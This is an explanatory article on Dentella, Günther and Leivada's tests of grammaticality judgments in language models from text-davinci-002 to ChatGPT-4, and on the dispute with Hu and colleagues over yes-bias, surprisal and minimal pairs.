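# Dentella, Günther and Leivada's test of larger language models on grammaticality judgments

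## The 2023 study and how it measured grammatical judgment

A grammaticality judgment is a yes-or-no answer to whether a sentence is grammatically correct. Linguists have collected these judgments for decades as evidence of what speakers know about their language. In the 2020s, some linguists began asking large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same judgments to find out whether models that write fluently also have a humanlike grasp of grammar.

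Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada have published two linked experiments on grammaticality judgments in language models. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023) compared three OpenAI models with 80 people and found that the models accepted most ungrammatical sentences. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024) gave part of the same test to two newer systems, Bard and ChatGPT-4, to see how larger models would perform. It took its sentences, measures and human data from the 2023 study.

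At the time of the 2023 study, Dentella was at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, and later moved to Pavia. Günther works at the psychology institute of the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, and Leivada at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona and ICREA, a Catalan research institution. According to Dentella and colleagues, Dentella and Leivada designed the study, Dentella carried it out and Günther analysed the data.

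### Judgments as evidence about grammar

Nobody can inspect a speaker's grammar directly. Most English speakers could not state the rule behind "I ate an apple", but they reject "I eated an apple" at once, and a linguist can infer the rule from many such reactions. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, describe such judgments as the empirical base of linguistics, though linguists still argue about how to elicit them and from whom.

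Inferring grammar from judgments relies on a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is knowledge of a language, and performance, which is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Distraction, drink or a short memory can disturb performance, so someone who loses track of a long sentence and misjudges it may still know the relevant rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* also records an objection from the usage-based view, which holds that the experience of using a language shapes its structure and that the distinction gives use too small a role.

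Leivada and Westergaard distinguish grammaticality from acceptability, which the word "correct" tends to blur. Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of the language, and acceptability is how a speaker perceives it. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many people, but it is ungrammatical because "I" supplies no second group to compare with the first. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" lacks a verb, but readers often don't notice. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical, with the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", but hardly anyone accepts it.

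Dentella and colleagues argue that people judge acceptability, and that fatigue or a wish to project a certain identity can sway their judgments. Models don't tire or have such wishes, so the researchers argue that their answers can reflect only grammaticality and expect them to be at least as stable as human ones. That expectation is open to doubt because chatbots, at default settings, pick their words partly at random, which makes their answers vary.

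### The models

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens that actually follow become more likely. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the tested systems descend, had 175 billion parameters in its largest version.

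A program trained to continue web pages is not necessarily good at answering questions, so developers train it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and a second model learned from the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model to favour outputs with high predicted ratings. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so size is not the only thing that affects how a model answers.

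Dentella, Günther and Leivada tested text-davinci-002 in November 2022, text-davinci-003 in January 2023 and ChatGPT in February 2023. Text-davinci-002 was trained on human-written or highly rated text. Text-davinci-003 added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a difference that Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also describes. ChatGPT came from the later GPT-3.5 series and was also trained with RLHF. OpenAI announced that both davinci models would become unavailable on 4 January 2024. Its *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT's early model that OpenAI sold to developers.

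### Sentences, prompts and participants

The test covered eight phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Several of them are traps that psycholinguists had already set for human readers:

- **Plural attraction:** a plural noun near the verb invites a plural verb although the subject is singular.
- **Anaphora:** a word such as "themselves" must match the noun it refers to, and in "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves" it matches the wrong one.
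- **Center embedding:** one clause sits inside another, and the ungrammatical versions lack a verb.
- **Comparatives:** "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sets a group against a single person.
- **Negative polarity items:** "ever" and "any" need a negation in the right position. In "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism", the "no" is shut away inside a relative clause.
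- **Intrusive resumption:** a superfluous pronoun fills a position that should stay empty.
- **Adjective order and adverb order:** these made up the last two sets.

Dentella and colleagues took the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" from the linguistic literature, and every ungrammatical sentence breaks a specific rule. The answer key is therefore based on theory, and people can reasonably disagree with it. The researchers give the example of a sentence containing "the child who the lawnmower had startled," which their key marks as grammatical but a stickler would reject because it uses "who" instead of "whom."

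Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" followed by one of 80 sentences. They presented each sentence ten times, in random order, which gave 800 answers per model and 2,400 in all.

The researchers recruited human participants, all native English speakers, through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Participants read the same question and pressed C for correct or N for not correct. To keep the session short, each person judged only one phenomenon, seeing ten sentences ten times each, plus ten attention checks built from "The new door is red" and a scrambled version of it. Ten people judged each phenomenon. The researchers excluded 14 others who failed at least one check. The median session took a little over nine minutes, or about five seconds per sentence.

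This division makes the comparison slightly uneven. Each person spent the whole session on one kind of contrast and could gradually work out what was being tested, whereas the models received all eight kinds mixed together. Critics later disputed the method on other grounds.

### Accuracy, oscillation and deviation

Accuracy is the share of answers that agree with the researchers' label. To measure instability the 2023 study uses two quantities. An oscillation is a change of answer from one presentation of a sentence to the next presentation of the same sentence. Ten presentations allow between zero and nine oscillations, because the first answer has no predecessor. Deviation is the number of times, out of ten, that the less frequent answer appeared, so it runs from zero to five. The more frequent answer is the preferred response. Dentella and colleagues illustrate the measures with four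 sequences of yes (Y) and no (N):

| Answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

Either the oscillation count or the deviation count would be misleading on its own. YYYYYNNNNN has only one oscillation, the same as a sequence with a single "no" at the end, but its five deviations show that the answers are evenly split, with no preferred response. YNYNYNYNYN also has five deviations, and only the oscillation count distinguishes an answerer that changed its answer once, perhaps after noticing something, from one that changed it every time.

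Deviation also limits accuracy, because a sentence with *d* deviations has 10 − *d* correct answers if the preferred response is right and *d* if it is wrong. Scoring only the preferred responses therefore shows whether a model's errors come from inconsistent answers or from a wrong preferred response.

### Results

The models were right 57.2% of the time on average, where guessing would yield 50%. Their overall scores did not differ significantly from one another. The proportion of yes answers did differ, and it explains most of what happened:

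| Model | Overall accuracy | Yes answers | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |
| All three | 57.2% | 74.7% | 81.9% | 32.5% |

The last two columns follow from the first two because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical. If *A* is the overall accuracy and *Y* is the share of yes answers, both in per cent, then accuracy is *A* + *Y* − 50 on grammatical sentences and *A* − *Y* + 50 on ungrammatical ones.

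A yes-response bias is a tendency to answer yes whether or not the sentence is grammatical. In the extreme case, a program that always prints "yes" would score 100% on grammatical sentences, 0% on ungrammatical ones and 50% overall. Judged on the grammatical sentences alone, it would seem to know English perfectly. The result for text-davinci-003 comes close to this. Compared with its predecessor, it gained about 26 points on grammatical sentences and lost about 32 on ungrammatical ones, as expected if a model answers yes more often but discriminates no better. No model scored above chance on ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues checked the result with d′, a statistic that compares yes answers to grammatical sentences with yes answers to ungrammatical ones and equals zero when there is no sensitivity to the difference. The average was 0.63, which indicates slight sensitivity.

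Difficulty varied by phenomenon, and the models as a group recognised violations at above-chance rates only for plural attraction. On grammatical center-embedded sentences their accuracy was only at chance, even though their bias toward answering yes should have helped. The researchers explain that noun-verb agreement leaves traces in the patterns of words that occur together, while nested clauses require a grasp of structure. This explanation fits the results, but it is an after-the-fact interpretation, since the study used only ten sentences per phenomenon and had no prior hypothesis about which would be harder.

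The models changed their answer roughly a fifth of the times they could have (95% confidence interval 18% to 26%) and averaged 1.84 deviations per sentence. The most stable model was text-davinci-003, probably because it nearly always said yes. On ungrammatical sentences, text-davinci-002's answers were close to random. Its previous answer did not help predict the next, and the confidence interval for its deviations ran from 2.83 to 3.77. Dentella and colleagues point out that this is below the maximum of five and infer that the model still leaned towards one answer. But ten tosses of a fair coin also produce fewer than five deviations on average. Their average is 3.77, the top of the model's interval.

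Inconsistent answers did not cause the models' errors. When the researchers scored only each model's preferred response to a sentence, accuracy rose on grammatical sentences, reaching 100% for text-davinci-003, and fell on ungrammatical ones. The share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, because occasional reversals had been hiding part of the models' bias toward yes.

The meaning of this instability is harder to settle. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the models applied no consistent strategy, right or wrong. But a program that draws each answer independently, with a fixed 87% probability of yes, would also switch between one answer and the next about 23% of the time. Dentella and colleagues anticipate a similar objection and reply that randomness may change the wording of an answer but should not change its truth value. That is a reasonable standard for a reliable tool,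 but failing to meet it is weaker evidence that a model has no information about the sentence's grammar.

The difference in accuracy between people and the models on grammatical sentences was not statistically significant. On ungrammatical sentences, people were far more accurate, well above chance, and also more stable. As the sentences were repeated, people became more accurate and changed their answers less often. The models showed no such general improvement, although ChatGPT seemed to gain a little on ungrammatical sentences. People may have improved partly because each of their sessions tested only one grammatical phenomenon, but that alone can't explain the large gap between people and the models on ungrammatical sentences.

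Dentella and colleagues suggest that the yes-response bias may come from a default strategy that developers built in or from the preponderance of grammatical English in the training text, but they call both explanations speculation. They mainly conclude that these models, at that stage of development, could not serve as theories of human language. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther stressed that they were claiming only that the tested models did not discern the boundaries of grammar as people do, on these phenomena and in this task. ICREA's publicity summary, *Artificial Intelligence applications do not understand the limits of grammar like humans*, made a broader claim in its title and called the three models the best available, although Dentella and colleagues had already mentioned GPT-4 and Bard as more recent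 in the 2023 study.

The obvious gap in the 2023 study was that it had not tested those newer systems. Its three models came from one family and differed most clearly in how OpenAI had fine-tuned them, so their similar scores gave little indication of how a much larger model would perform. ChatGPT-4 turned out to be more accurate, but the study left open whether greater size would also make a model's judgments match human ones, especially on ungrammatical sentences.

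## The test of Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4

In September 2023, Dentella and colleagues tested two newer systems, Google's chatbot Bard and ChatGPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. They reused the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and from people that the 2023 study had collected. The follow-up came out as a preprint in April 2024 and in the journal PLOS ONE on 17 July 2025.

Dentella and colleagues collected their data before the main published critique of the 2023 study existed, although the follow-up study discusses it. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) circulated that critique, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, in February 2024. PNAS, which had published the 2023 study, published the critique as a letter on 26 August.

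### The forty sentences

The test used four of the original eight phenomena: anaphora, center embedding, comparatives and negative polarity items. Dentella and colleagues chose them because the three earlier OpenAI models had done badly on them. Each phenomenon again had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences, for a total of 40. The researchers asked the same question as before and again presented each sentence ten times in random order. This gave 400 answers per model and 1,200 in total, of which 800 were new.

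Dentella, Günther and Leivada used the public chat interfaces at default settings, partly because they wanted to evaluate the language the systems produce for ordinary users and partly because ChatGPT-4's word probabilities were not available.

Here is one pair for each phenomenon, slightly shortened:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | The police officer who aided the brilliant detectives reportedly disguised himself | The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves |
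| Center embedding | The picture that the artist who the school had expelled was copying was printed | The shirt that the seamstress who the officer had investigated needed to be dry cleaned |
| Comparatives | More one-year-olds took their first steps than 10-month-olds did | More couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did |
| Negative polarity items | No customers that the salesmen assisted have expressed any optimism | The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism |

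In the anaphora pair, "himself" agrees with "officer", but "themselves" does not agree with "foreman", though some English speakers accept "themselves" for one person.

The center-embedded sentences are easiest to check from the inside out. In one, the school had expelled the artist, the artist was copying the picture, and the picture was printed, so each of the three nouns has its own verb. In the other, the officer had investigated the seamstress and the shirt needed cleaning, but there is no verb for what the seamstress did to the shirt.

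The grammatical comparative compares two groups of babies, whereas Sandra's sister is only one person. In the last pair, "no customers" is the subject of the whole sentence, so its negation extends to "any optimism", but the negation in "no businessmen" applies only within the clause about the lawyers.

People make mistakes on many of these sentences too. For three of the phenomena, Dentella and colleagues drew on research into grammatical illusions, which are ungrammatical sentences that people tend to accept. The sources were Gibson and Thomas (1999) for center embedding, Parker and Phillips (2016) for negative polarity illusions, and Wellwood and colleagues (2018) for the comparative illusion. According to Hu and colleagues, the people in the 2023 study got 47.1% of the center-embedding judgments right, slightly worse than guessing.

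### Accuracy

ChatGPT-4 answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, and people 76.1%. On grammatical sentences ChatGPT-4 scored 93.5%. Since half of the sentences were grammatical, the overall score is the average of the scores for the two conditions, and the score *x* on ungrammatical sentences follows:

(93.5 + *x*) / 2 = 80.3, so *x* = 160.6 − 93.5 = 67.1

ChatGPT-4 was right on 187 of 200 presentations of grammatical sentences and about 134 of 200 presentations of ungrammatical ones. It was the only model to score above chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and Dentella and colleagues conclude that it did not show the other models' yes-response bias. But the counts suggest that it had a weaker bias. It answered yes about 253 times out of 400 (63%), and about five in six of its errors came from accepting ungrammatical sentences.

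It was nevertheless much better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. Its d′, the measure of sensitivity from the 2023 study, is about 1.95 when calculated from these totals. The earlier models averaged 0.63, but that average covers all eight phenomena.

Dentella and colleagues graph people's scores in each condition without printing the numbers, but their other results put limits on those scores. They report that people did better than ChatGPT-4 on ungrammatical sentences, so people scored above 67.1% on those. Since people averaged 76.1%, they must have scored below 85.1% on grammatical sentences. ChatGPT-4 therefore beat people by more than eight points on grammatical sentences, a larger gap than the one by which it trailed them on ungrammatical sentences.

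To test these differences, the researchers used generalized linear mixed models, which estimated the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) while allowing for some sentences being harder than others. On the same sentence, ChatGPT-4's odds of being right were about 5.6 times those of ChatGPT-3.5. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 did not differ significantly (*p* = .111). Across the three models, the odds of a correct answer were about a ninth as high for ungrammatical sentences as for grammatical ones. The size of that drop did not differ significantly between models (*p* = .110). ChatGPT-4 did better on both kinds of sentence, with no clear sign that it had narrowed the gap between them, though 40 sentences are too few to show that the gap stayed the same.

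The evidence that ChatGPT-4 was worse than people on ungrammatical sentences is less direct than the evidence that its total score was higher. It comes from an interaction (*p* < .001), meaning that the gap between ChatGPT-4 and people was different for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An interaction could also occur if ChatGPT-4 were far ahead on grammatical sentences and level with people on ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues report no separate test of accuracy on ungrammatical sentences.

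When they counted only the preferred response to each sentence, the interaction was no longer significant (*p* = .161), and neither was the overall difference between ChatGPT-4 and people (*p* = .069). With only 40 preferred responses from ChatGPT-4, this analysis could easily miss a moderate difference, so it does not establish that the two were equal.

Another problem with the human comparison is that the analysis allowed for differences between sentences but had no term for differences between people. Each participant judged the same sentence ten times, and ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from ten people. Ignoring this tends to make the human averages look more precise than they are, so the *p*-values for comparisons with people are probably too small.

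### Changes of answer

ChatGPT-4 was more stable than the smaller models. Its odds of an oscillation were about 40% of ChatGPT-3.5's, and it averaged about one fewer deviation per sentence. People were slightly more stable than ChatGPT-4. It changed its answer at 45 of 360 opportunities (nine for each of 40 sentences), a rate of 12.5%, compared with 9.6% for people (*p* = .029).

ChatGPT-4 had 1.03 deviations per sentence and people had 0.81, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .159). On both measures, ChatGPT-4 was steadier than people on grammatical sentences and less steady on ungrammatical ones.

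A chatbot that samples its answers will oscillate even if its assessment of a sentence doesn't change. If a system gives its preferred answer with a fixed probability *p*, independently each time, two consecutive answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either answer can come first. On this simple account, ChatGPT-4's oscillation rate of 12.5% means that it gave its preferred answer about 93% of the time, and people's rate of 9.6% means that they gave theirs about 95% of the time.

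The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every sentence, which is unlikely. If it were, ten presentations would produce about 0.7 deviations for ChatGPT-4 and 0.5 for people, both fewer than observed. Near-unanimous answers to some sentences and divided answers to others would help explain the excess.

Oscillation also depends on a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. If developers lower it to the minimum, the model picks the most probable word almost every time, and most oscillations would disappear without the model having learned anything more about grammar. Its accuracy would then come close to that of its preferred responses, on which ChatGPT-4 and people did not differ significantly. People waver for other reasons, such as fatigue, so similar rates of oscillation in people and chatbots may have different causes.

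### Repeated presentations

Dentella and colleagues also examined whether accuracy changed when the same sentences were repeated. Bard improved on ungrammatical sentences and got worse on grammatical ones, ChatGPT-3.5 got worse on both, and ChatGPT-4 improved on grammatical ones. They found no evidence that any of the three models became more or less stable.

The preprint and the journal article differ on how ChatGPT-4 compares with people under repetition. In the preprint, Dentella and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT-4's accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell slightly with repetition while people's rose. They based this on a graph of the statistical model's predictions and a significant three-way interaction between repetition, condition and type of respondent. They did not test the decline itself.

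The journal version adds the missing tests. On ungrammatical sentences, ChatGPT-4's log-odds of a correct answer changed by an estimated −0.04 with each repetition, which is not significantly different from zero (*p* = .514). The trend for people differed from this by 0.05, also not a significant difference (*p* = .382). The two estimates imply a human trend of about 0.01, or practically no improvement. The significant result was for grammatical sentences, where ChatGPT-4's odds of a correct answer rose by about 46% with each repetition, more than people's did.

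The journal article's summary still describes ChatGPT-4's accuracy on ungrammatical sentences as decreasing, and the discussion contrasts this with human improvement in both conditions. The article's own tests do not support that contrast.

It is also unclear why repeating a question should change a chatbot's accuracy. Dentella and colleagues do not state whether each question opened a new conversation. If it did, ChatGPT-4 had no access to its earlier answers. If many questions shared a conversation, earlier exchanges could have affected later ones, and the ten answers to a sentence would not be independent, although the sampling calculation assumes they are.

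### Model size and earlier exposure

The number of parameters was the study's only predictor of performance. Dentella and colleagues attribute 137 billion parameters to Bard, 175 billion to ChatGPT-3.5 and 1.5 trillion to ChatGPT-4. They used the models through chat interfaces, so they could not check these sizes. Bard's figure comes from a 2022 paper on LaMDA, a Google conversational model, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. The case for an effect of scale therefore depends on these figures being right.

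Even if all three figures are right, the study in practice compares one large model with two smaller ones of similar size. ChatGPT-3.5 would be only 28% larger than Bard, while ChatGPT-4 would be nearly nine times as large as ChatGPT-3.5. Dentella and colleagues take the similar scores of Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 as evidence that scaling does not always improve performance, but differences between the two companies' data and training could easily hide the effect of such a small increase in size.

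Other differences between the models could also explain ChatGPT-4's lead. ChatGPT-4 was multimodal, handling images as well as text, and its training data and fine-tuning may have differed from those of the other two. Fine-tuning can have a large effect, as OpenAI had shown when its small RLHF-trained model outperformed the untuned GPT-3. The statistical analysis cannot separate these influences because its predictor was the identity of each model, not the number of parameters. Dentella and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the results come from better next-word prediction, RLHF or both.

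The choice of phenomena may also have exaggerated ChatGPT-4's advantage over ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers picked phenomena on which the earlier models, including ChatGPT-3.5, had done badly, and then reused ChatGPT-3.5's answers. Some of those low scores may have been due to chance. The researchers collected new answers from ChatGPT-4, so its scores did not have the same disadvantage.

As further evidence that larger models do better, Dentella and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4 beat people overall, whereas the 2023 study found no significant main effect when comparing ChatGPT-3.5 with people. But the 2023 result combined all three models tested and covered only grammatical sentences, and people did much better than the models on ungrammatical ones.

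Another possible explanation is that the newer systems had already encountered the test. Dentella and colleagues had posted the sentences and ChatGPT-3.5's results in a public repository before they tested Bard and ChatGPT-4. They acknowledge that the two systems may have seen this material, and argue that it should have helped them, which would make the remaining errors more significant. That is a fair argument about the errors, but familiarity with the sentences could also have raised ChatGPT-4's score, which weakens the inference that its size explains the improvement. There is no direct evidence that either system had learned from the repository, and Bard's results show no obvious benefit.

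### The human average

The abstract describes a comparison between ChatGPT-4 and 80 people on the same sentences. In the 2023 study, however, each person judged only one phenomenon, and ten people judged each phenomenon. So only 40 of the 80 could have judged sentences from the four phenomena in the follow-up study.

The reported statistics suggest that the human averages may nevertheless include all 80 people. The analysis of deviations has one data point for each person and sentence, so 40 people judging ten sentences each would supply 400 data points, and ChatGPT-4 would add 40, for a total of 440. Dentella and colleagues report 766 degrees of freedom for this analysis, and 792 in the preprint. Degrees of freedom reflect how much independent information a test has, and they should not normally exceed the number of data points. If the analysis included all 80 people, there would be 840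 data points, which fits both figures. The comparison of the three language models has 114 degrees of freedom, which fits the expected 120 data points.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If people averaged 76.1% on these four phenomena and 47.1% on center embedding, they must have averaged almost 86% on the other three. Two of those involve known illusions, and on the third, anaphora, Hu and colleagues found a group of participants who accepted every sentence.

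This doesn't prove that the averages cover all eight phenomena. If they do, the study compared people on eight phenomena with ChatGPT-4 on four, and comparing them on the same four could change both ChatGPT-4's lead over people and its deficit on ungrammatical sentences. The direction of the change is hard to predict because the omitted phenomena include both intrusive resumption, on which people's answers closely matched the researchers' labels, and adverb order, on which people accepted 43% of the sentences labelled ungrammatical.

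Another difference was that people had to press C or N, while the models could reply in their own words, which the researchers coded afterwards. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentences from the 2023 study with the full instructions people had received, including the choice between C and N. GPT-4 was more accurate than people when the answers were scored by the original labels.

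## The dispute over judgments and probabilities

Hu and colleagues re-examined the sentences of the 2023 study and concluded nearly the opposite, that language models have a strong and humanlike command of grammar. They argued that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to test what a model has learned, and instead measured the probabilities that models assign to sentences. They also disputed some of the labels. Dentella, Günther and Leivada published two replies, and researchers on both sides have since run new experiments.

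### Minimal pairs

Hu and colleagues argue that the question in the 2023 study tests a model's understanding of the phrase "grammatically correct" as well as its grasp of grammar, and so underestimates its grasp of grammar. Many people, similarly, speak English well without being able to explain what the phrase means.

Using probabilities avoids the question. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its successive words. These products are tiny, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

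Long sentences and rare words also have high surprisal, so linguists compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one ungrammatical. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) pairs "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The grammatical sentence is about 3.25 times as probable, a difference of 1.7 bits.

Hu and colleagues wrote a grammatical or ungrammatical counterpart for each of the 80 original sentences. The two davinci models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except in center embedding, where people do no better than chance either. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

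These correlations are weaker evidence of a humanlike grasp of grammar than they seem. Half of the sentences are ungrammatical, and people reject most of those. Any measure that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences will therefore correlate with human answers, even if it does not predict which ungrammatical sentences people find worst.

### The missing cut-off

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that people in the experiment judged one sentence at a time, without a paired sentence to compare it with. They add that more than half of the sentences in the critics' re-evaluation were new. They also argue that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some level of surprisal should divide grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

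Dentella, Günther and Leivada searched the critics' data for the probability cut-off that sorted the most sentences correctly. The best cut-off sorted 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about what the models had scored by answering questions. In a longer reply, from April 2024, the three researchers did the same for 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used the sentences from the dispute and from BLiMP, a standard collection of about 67,000 English minimal pairs, and the best cut-offs were right 55% to 61% of the time. These figures are generous, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same sentences they scored.

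A model can nevertheless rank every pair correctly and have no usable cut-off. Suppose it gives three pairs these surprisals (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks / The dog bark | 20 bits | 26 bits |
| The dog near the gates barks / The dog near the gates bark | 45 bits | 51 bits |
| The borzoi near the sluice gates whimpers / The borzoi near the sluice gates whimper | 80 bits | 86 bits |

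The two sentences in each pair differ by 6 bits, which makes the grammatical one 64 times as probable as the other. But a cut-off at 23 bits wrongly rejects two grammatical sentences, one at 83 bits wrongly accepts two ungrammatical sentences, and one at 48 bits makes one mistake of each kind. No cut-off classifies more than four of the six sentences correctly. With 40 pairs spread the same way, the best cut-off would be right for 41 of 80 sentences, or 51%.

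A model can therefore do poorly with a cut-off even if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability in every pair. The three researchers reply that people don't need a second sentence for comparison, so a model that does need one already differs from people. They also suggest that models may give well-formed sentences higher probabilities because such sentences are more common in their training text. The frequency of these exact sentences can hardly be the explanation, since most of them were probably not in the davinci models' training text. The models must have generalised from something, but the pairs alone can't show whether it was a rule of grammar or a looser association between words.

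### Disputed labels

The critics also question the answer key, including its treatment of singular "themselves" as an error. Hu and colleagues found one group of participants who accepted every anaphora sentence and another whose answers matched the key. If fatigue or another performance factor caused the errors, as Dentella and colleagues argue, it would be odd for it to affect only the first group. The critics think the two groups have different standards for what is acceptable.

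The grouping is evidence against random slips, which would have left more people between the groups. But it could still result from a grammatical illusion, since the plural "miners" in the sentence about the foreman and the coal miners could mislead the same reader all ten times.

Leivada and colleagues do not discuss these labels in their PNAS reply. They maintain that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, which does not settle whose rules count when speakers differ.

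The follow-up study dropped adverb order, another set with disputed labels, but kept anaphora. A quarter of its ungrammatical sentences are the five with "themselves", so someone who accepts that usage and makes no other mistake would score 75% on the ungrammatical sentences. Some of ChatGPT-4's errors, and some of people's, may therefore reflect a disagreement about usage.

### The two-key prompt

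When Hu and colleagues gave models the same choice between C and N that people had, the yes-response bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo joined GPT-4 in outperforming people. Text-davinci-003 had shown the strongest bias in the 2023 study. That bias evidently depended on how the researchers asked the question, but the model was unable to tell the sentences apart either way.

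Other work also suggests that a yes bias is not a fixed property of language models. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* describes tests of 16 open models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. The bias varied greatly from model to model and differed from the bias found in humans, and correcting for it made the models more accurate.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella suggest that the newer models may have done well because the test was already online. They also criticise how their critics scored the replies. The critics counted the final letter of "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer, and left out a sentence about a lesson on the Civil War that contained neither answer letter.

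When the three researchers counted all such replies as errors, people were more accurate than the davinci models. This changes little, since the critics had already reported that the davinci models performed near chance. The three researchers accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, though they point out that GPT-4 once called the same sentence both correct and incorrect. Odd replies are a fair reason to doubt that a model approaches the task as a person would, but a few of them don't invalidate a high score.

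### The human-like paradox

In their longer reply, the three researchers use the term "human-like paradox" for calling a model's behaviour humanlike without comparable data from humans. Hu and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with people's yes-or-no answers, but sentence probabilities cannot be measured directly in people. The three researchers add that a model that outperforms people is not behaving like them, and that even matching scores on one task do not imply a humanlike ability, since the match may be coincidental.

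The objection about missing data is the weaker part of this argument. Scientists often relate two different measures. Psycholinguists, for example, relate a word's surprisal to how hard people find it to process. Correlating surprisal with human judgments is also legitimate, although the correlation in this dispute was too coarse to show much.

The point about outperforming people is stronger. Since people fail at center embedding, a model that scored perfectly on it would be less like them than a model that also failed. It also weakens the follow-up study, which measures humanlikeness mainly by accuracy against the researchers' labels, because two groups can have the same accuracy and make their mistakes on different sentences. A better test would check whether the same sentences are difficult for models and people, including within the ungrammatical set.

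The paradox also doesn't support the narrower claim that models judge grammar less well than people, because a model that outperforms people may be unlike them but is not worse at the task.

### Why probability and grammaticality come apart

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that cut-offs work badly and explain why they should. Three of the five had also written the 2024 critique. In their theory, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, *m*, and on whether the speaker expresses it grammatically. If errors are rare and small, then approximately:

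log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(*m*) + log *ε* + log *A*

Here *ε* is the small chance of an error, and *A* adjusts for how many errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. The two sentences in a good minimal pair share a message, so subtracting one line from the other removes log P(*m*) and leaves only the drop in log probability due to the error. Unrelated sentences have different messages, and the difference in log P(*m*) can easily exceed that drop. In the invented example, the messages account for 20, 45 and 80 bits and the error for only 6.

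Comparing the probabilities of two sentences can mislead even when they differ by only one letter. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon. Sentence length is also a problem, because grammatical sentences have no maximum length and become less probable as they grow. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

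Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, as they should if both depend on a shared message. The researchers measured how well probability separates unpaired English sentences using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with adjustments for sentence length and word frequency, although the same models ranked about 80% of pairs correctly.

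Leivada and colleagues had insisted on comparing "apples with apples", meaning that people and models should take the same test. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit what it measures, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Their theory implies that the lack of a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is no evidence against grammatical knowledge. But it does not answer the other half of the objection, because a model that ranks pairs of sentences correctly has not yet shown that it can classify a sentence on its own.

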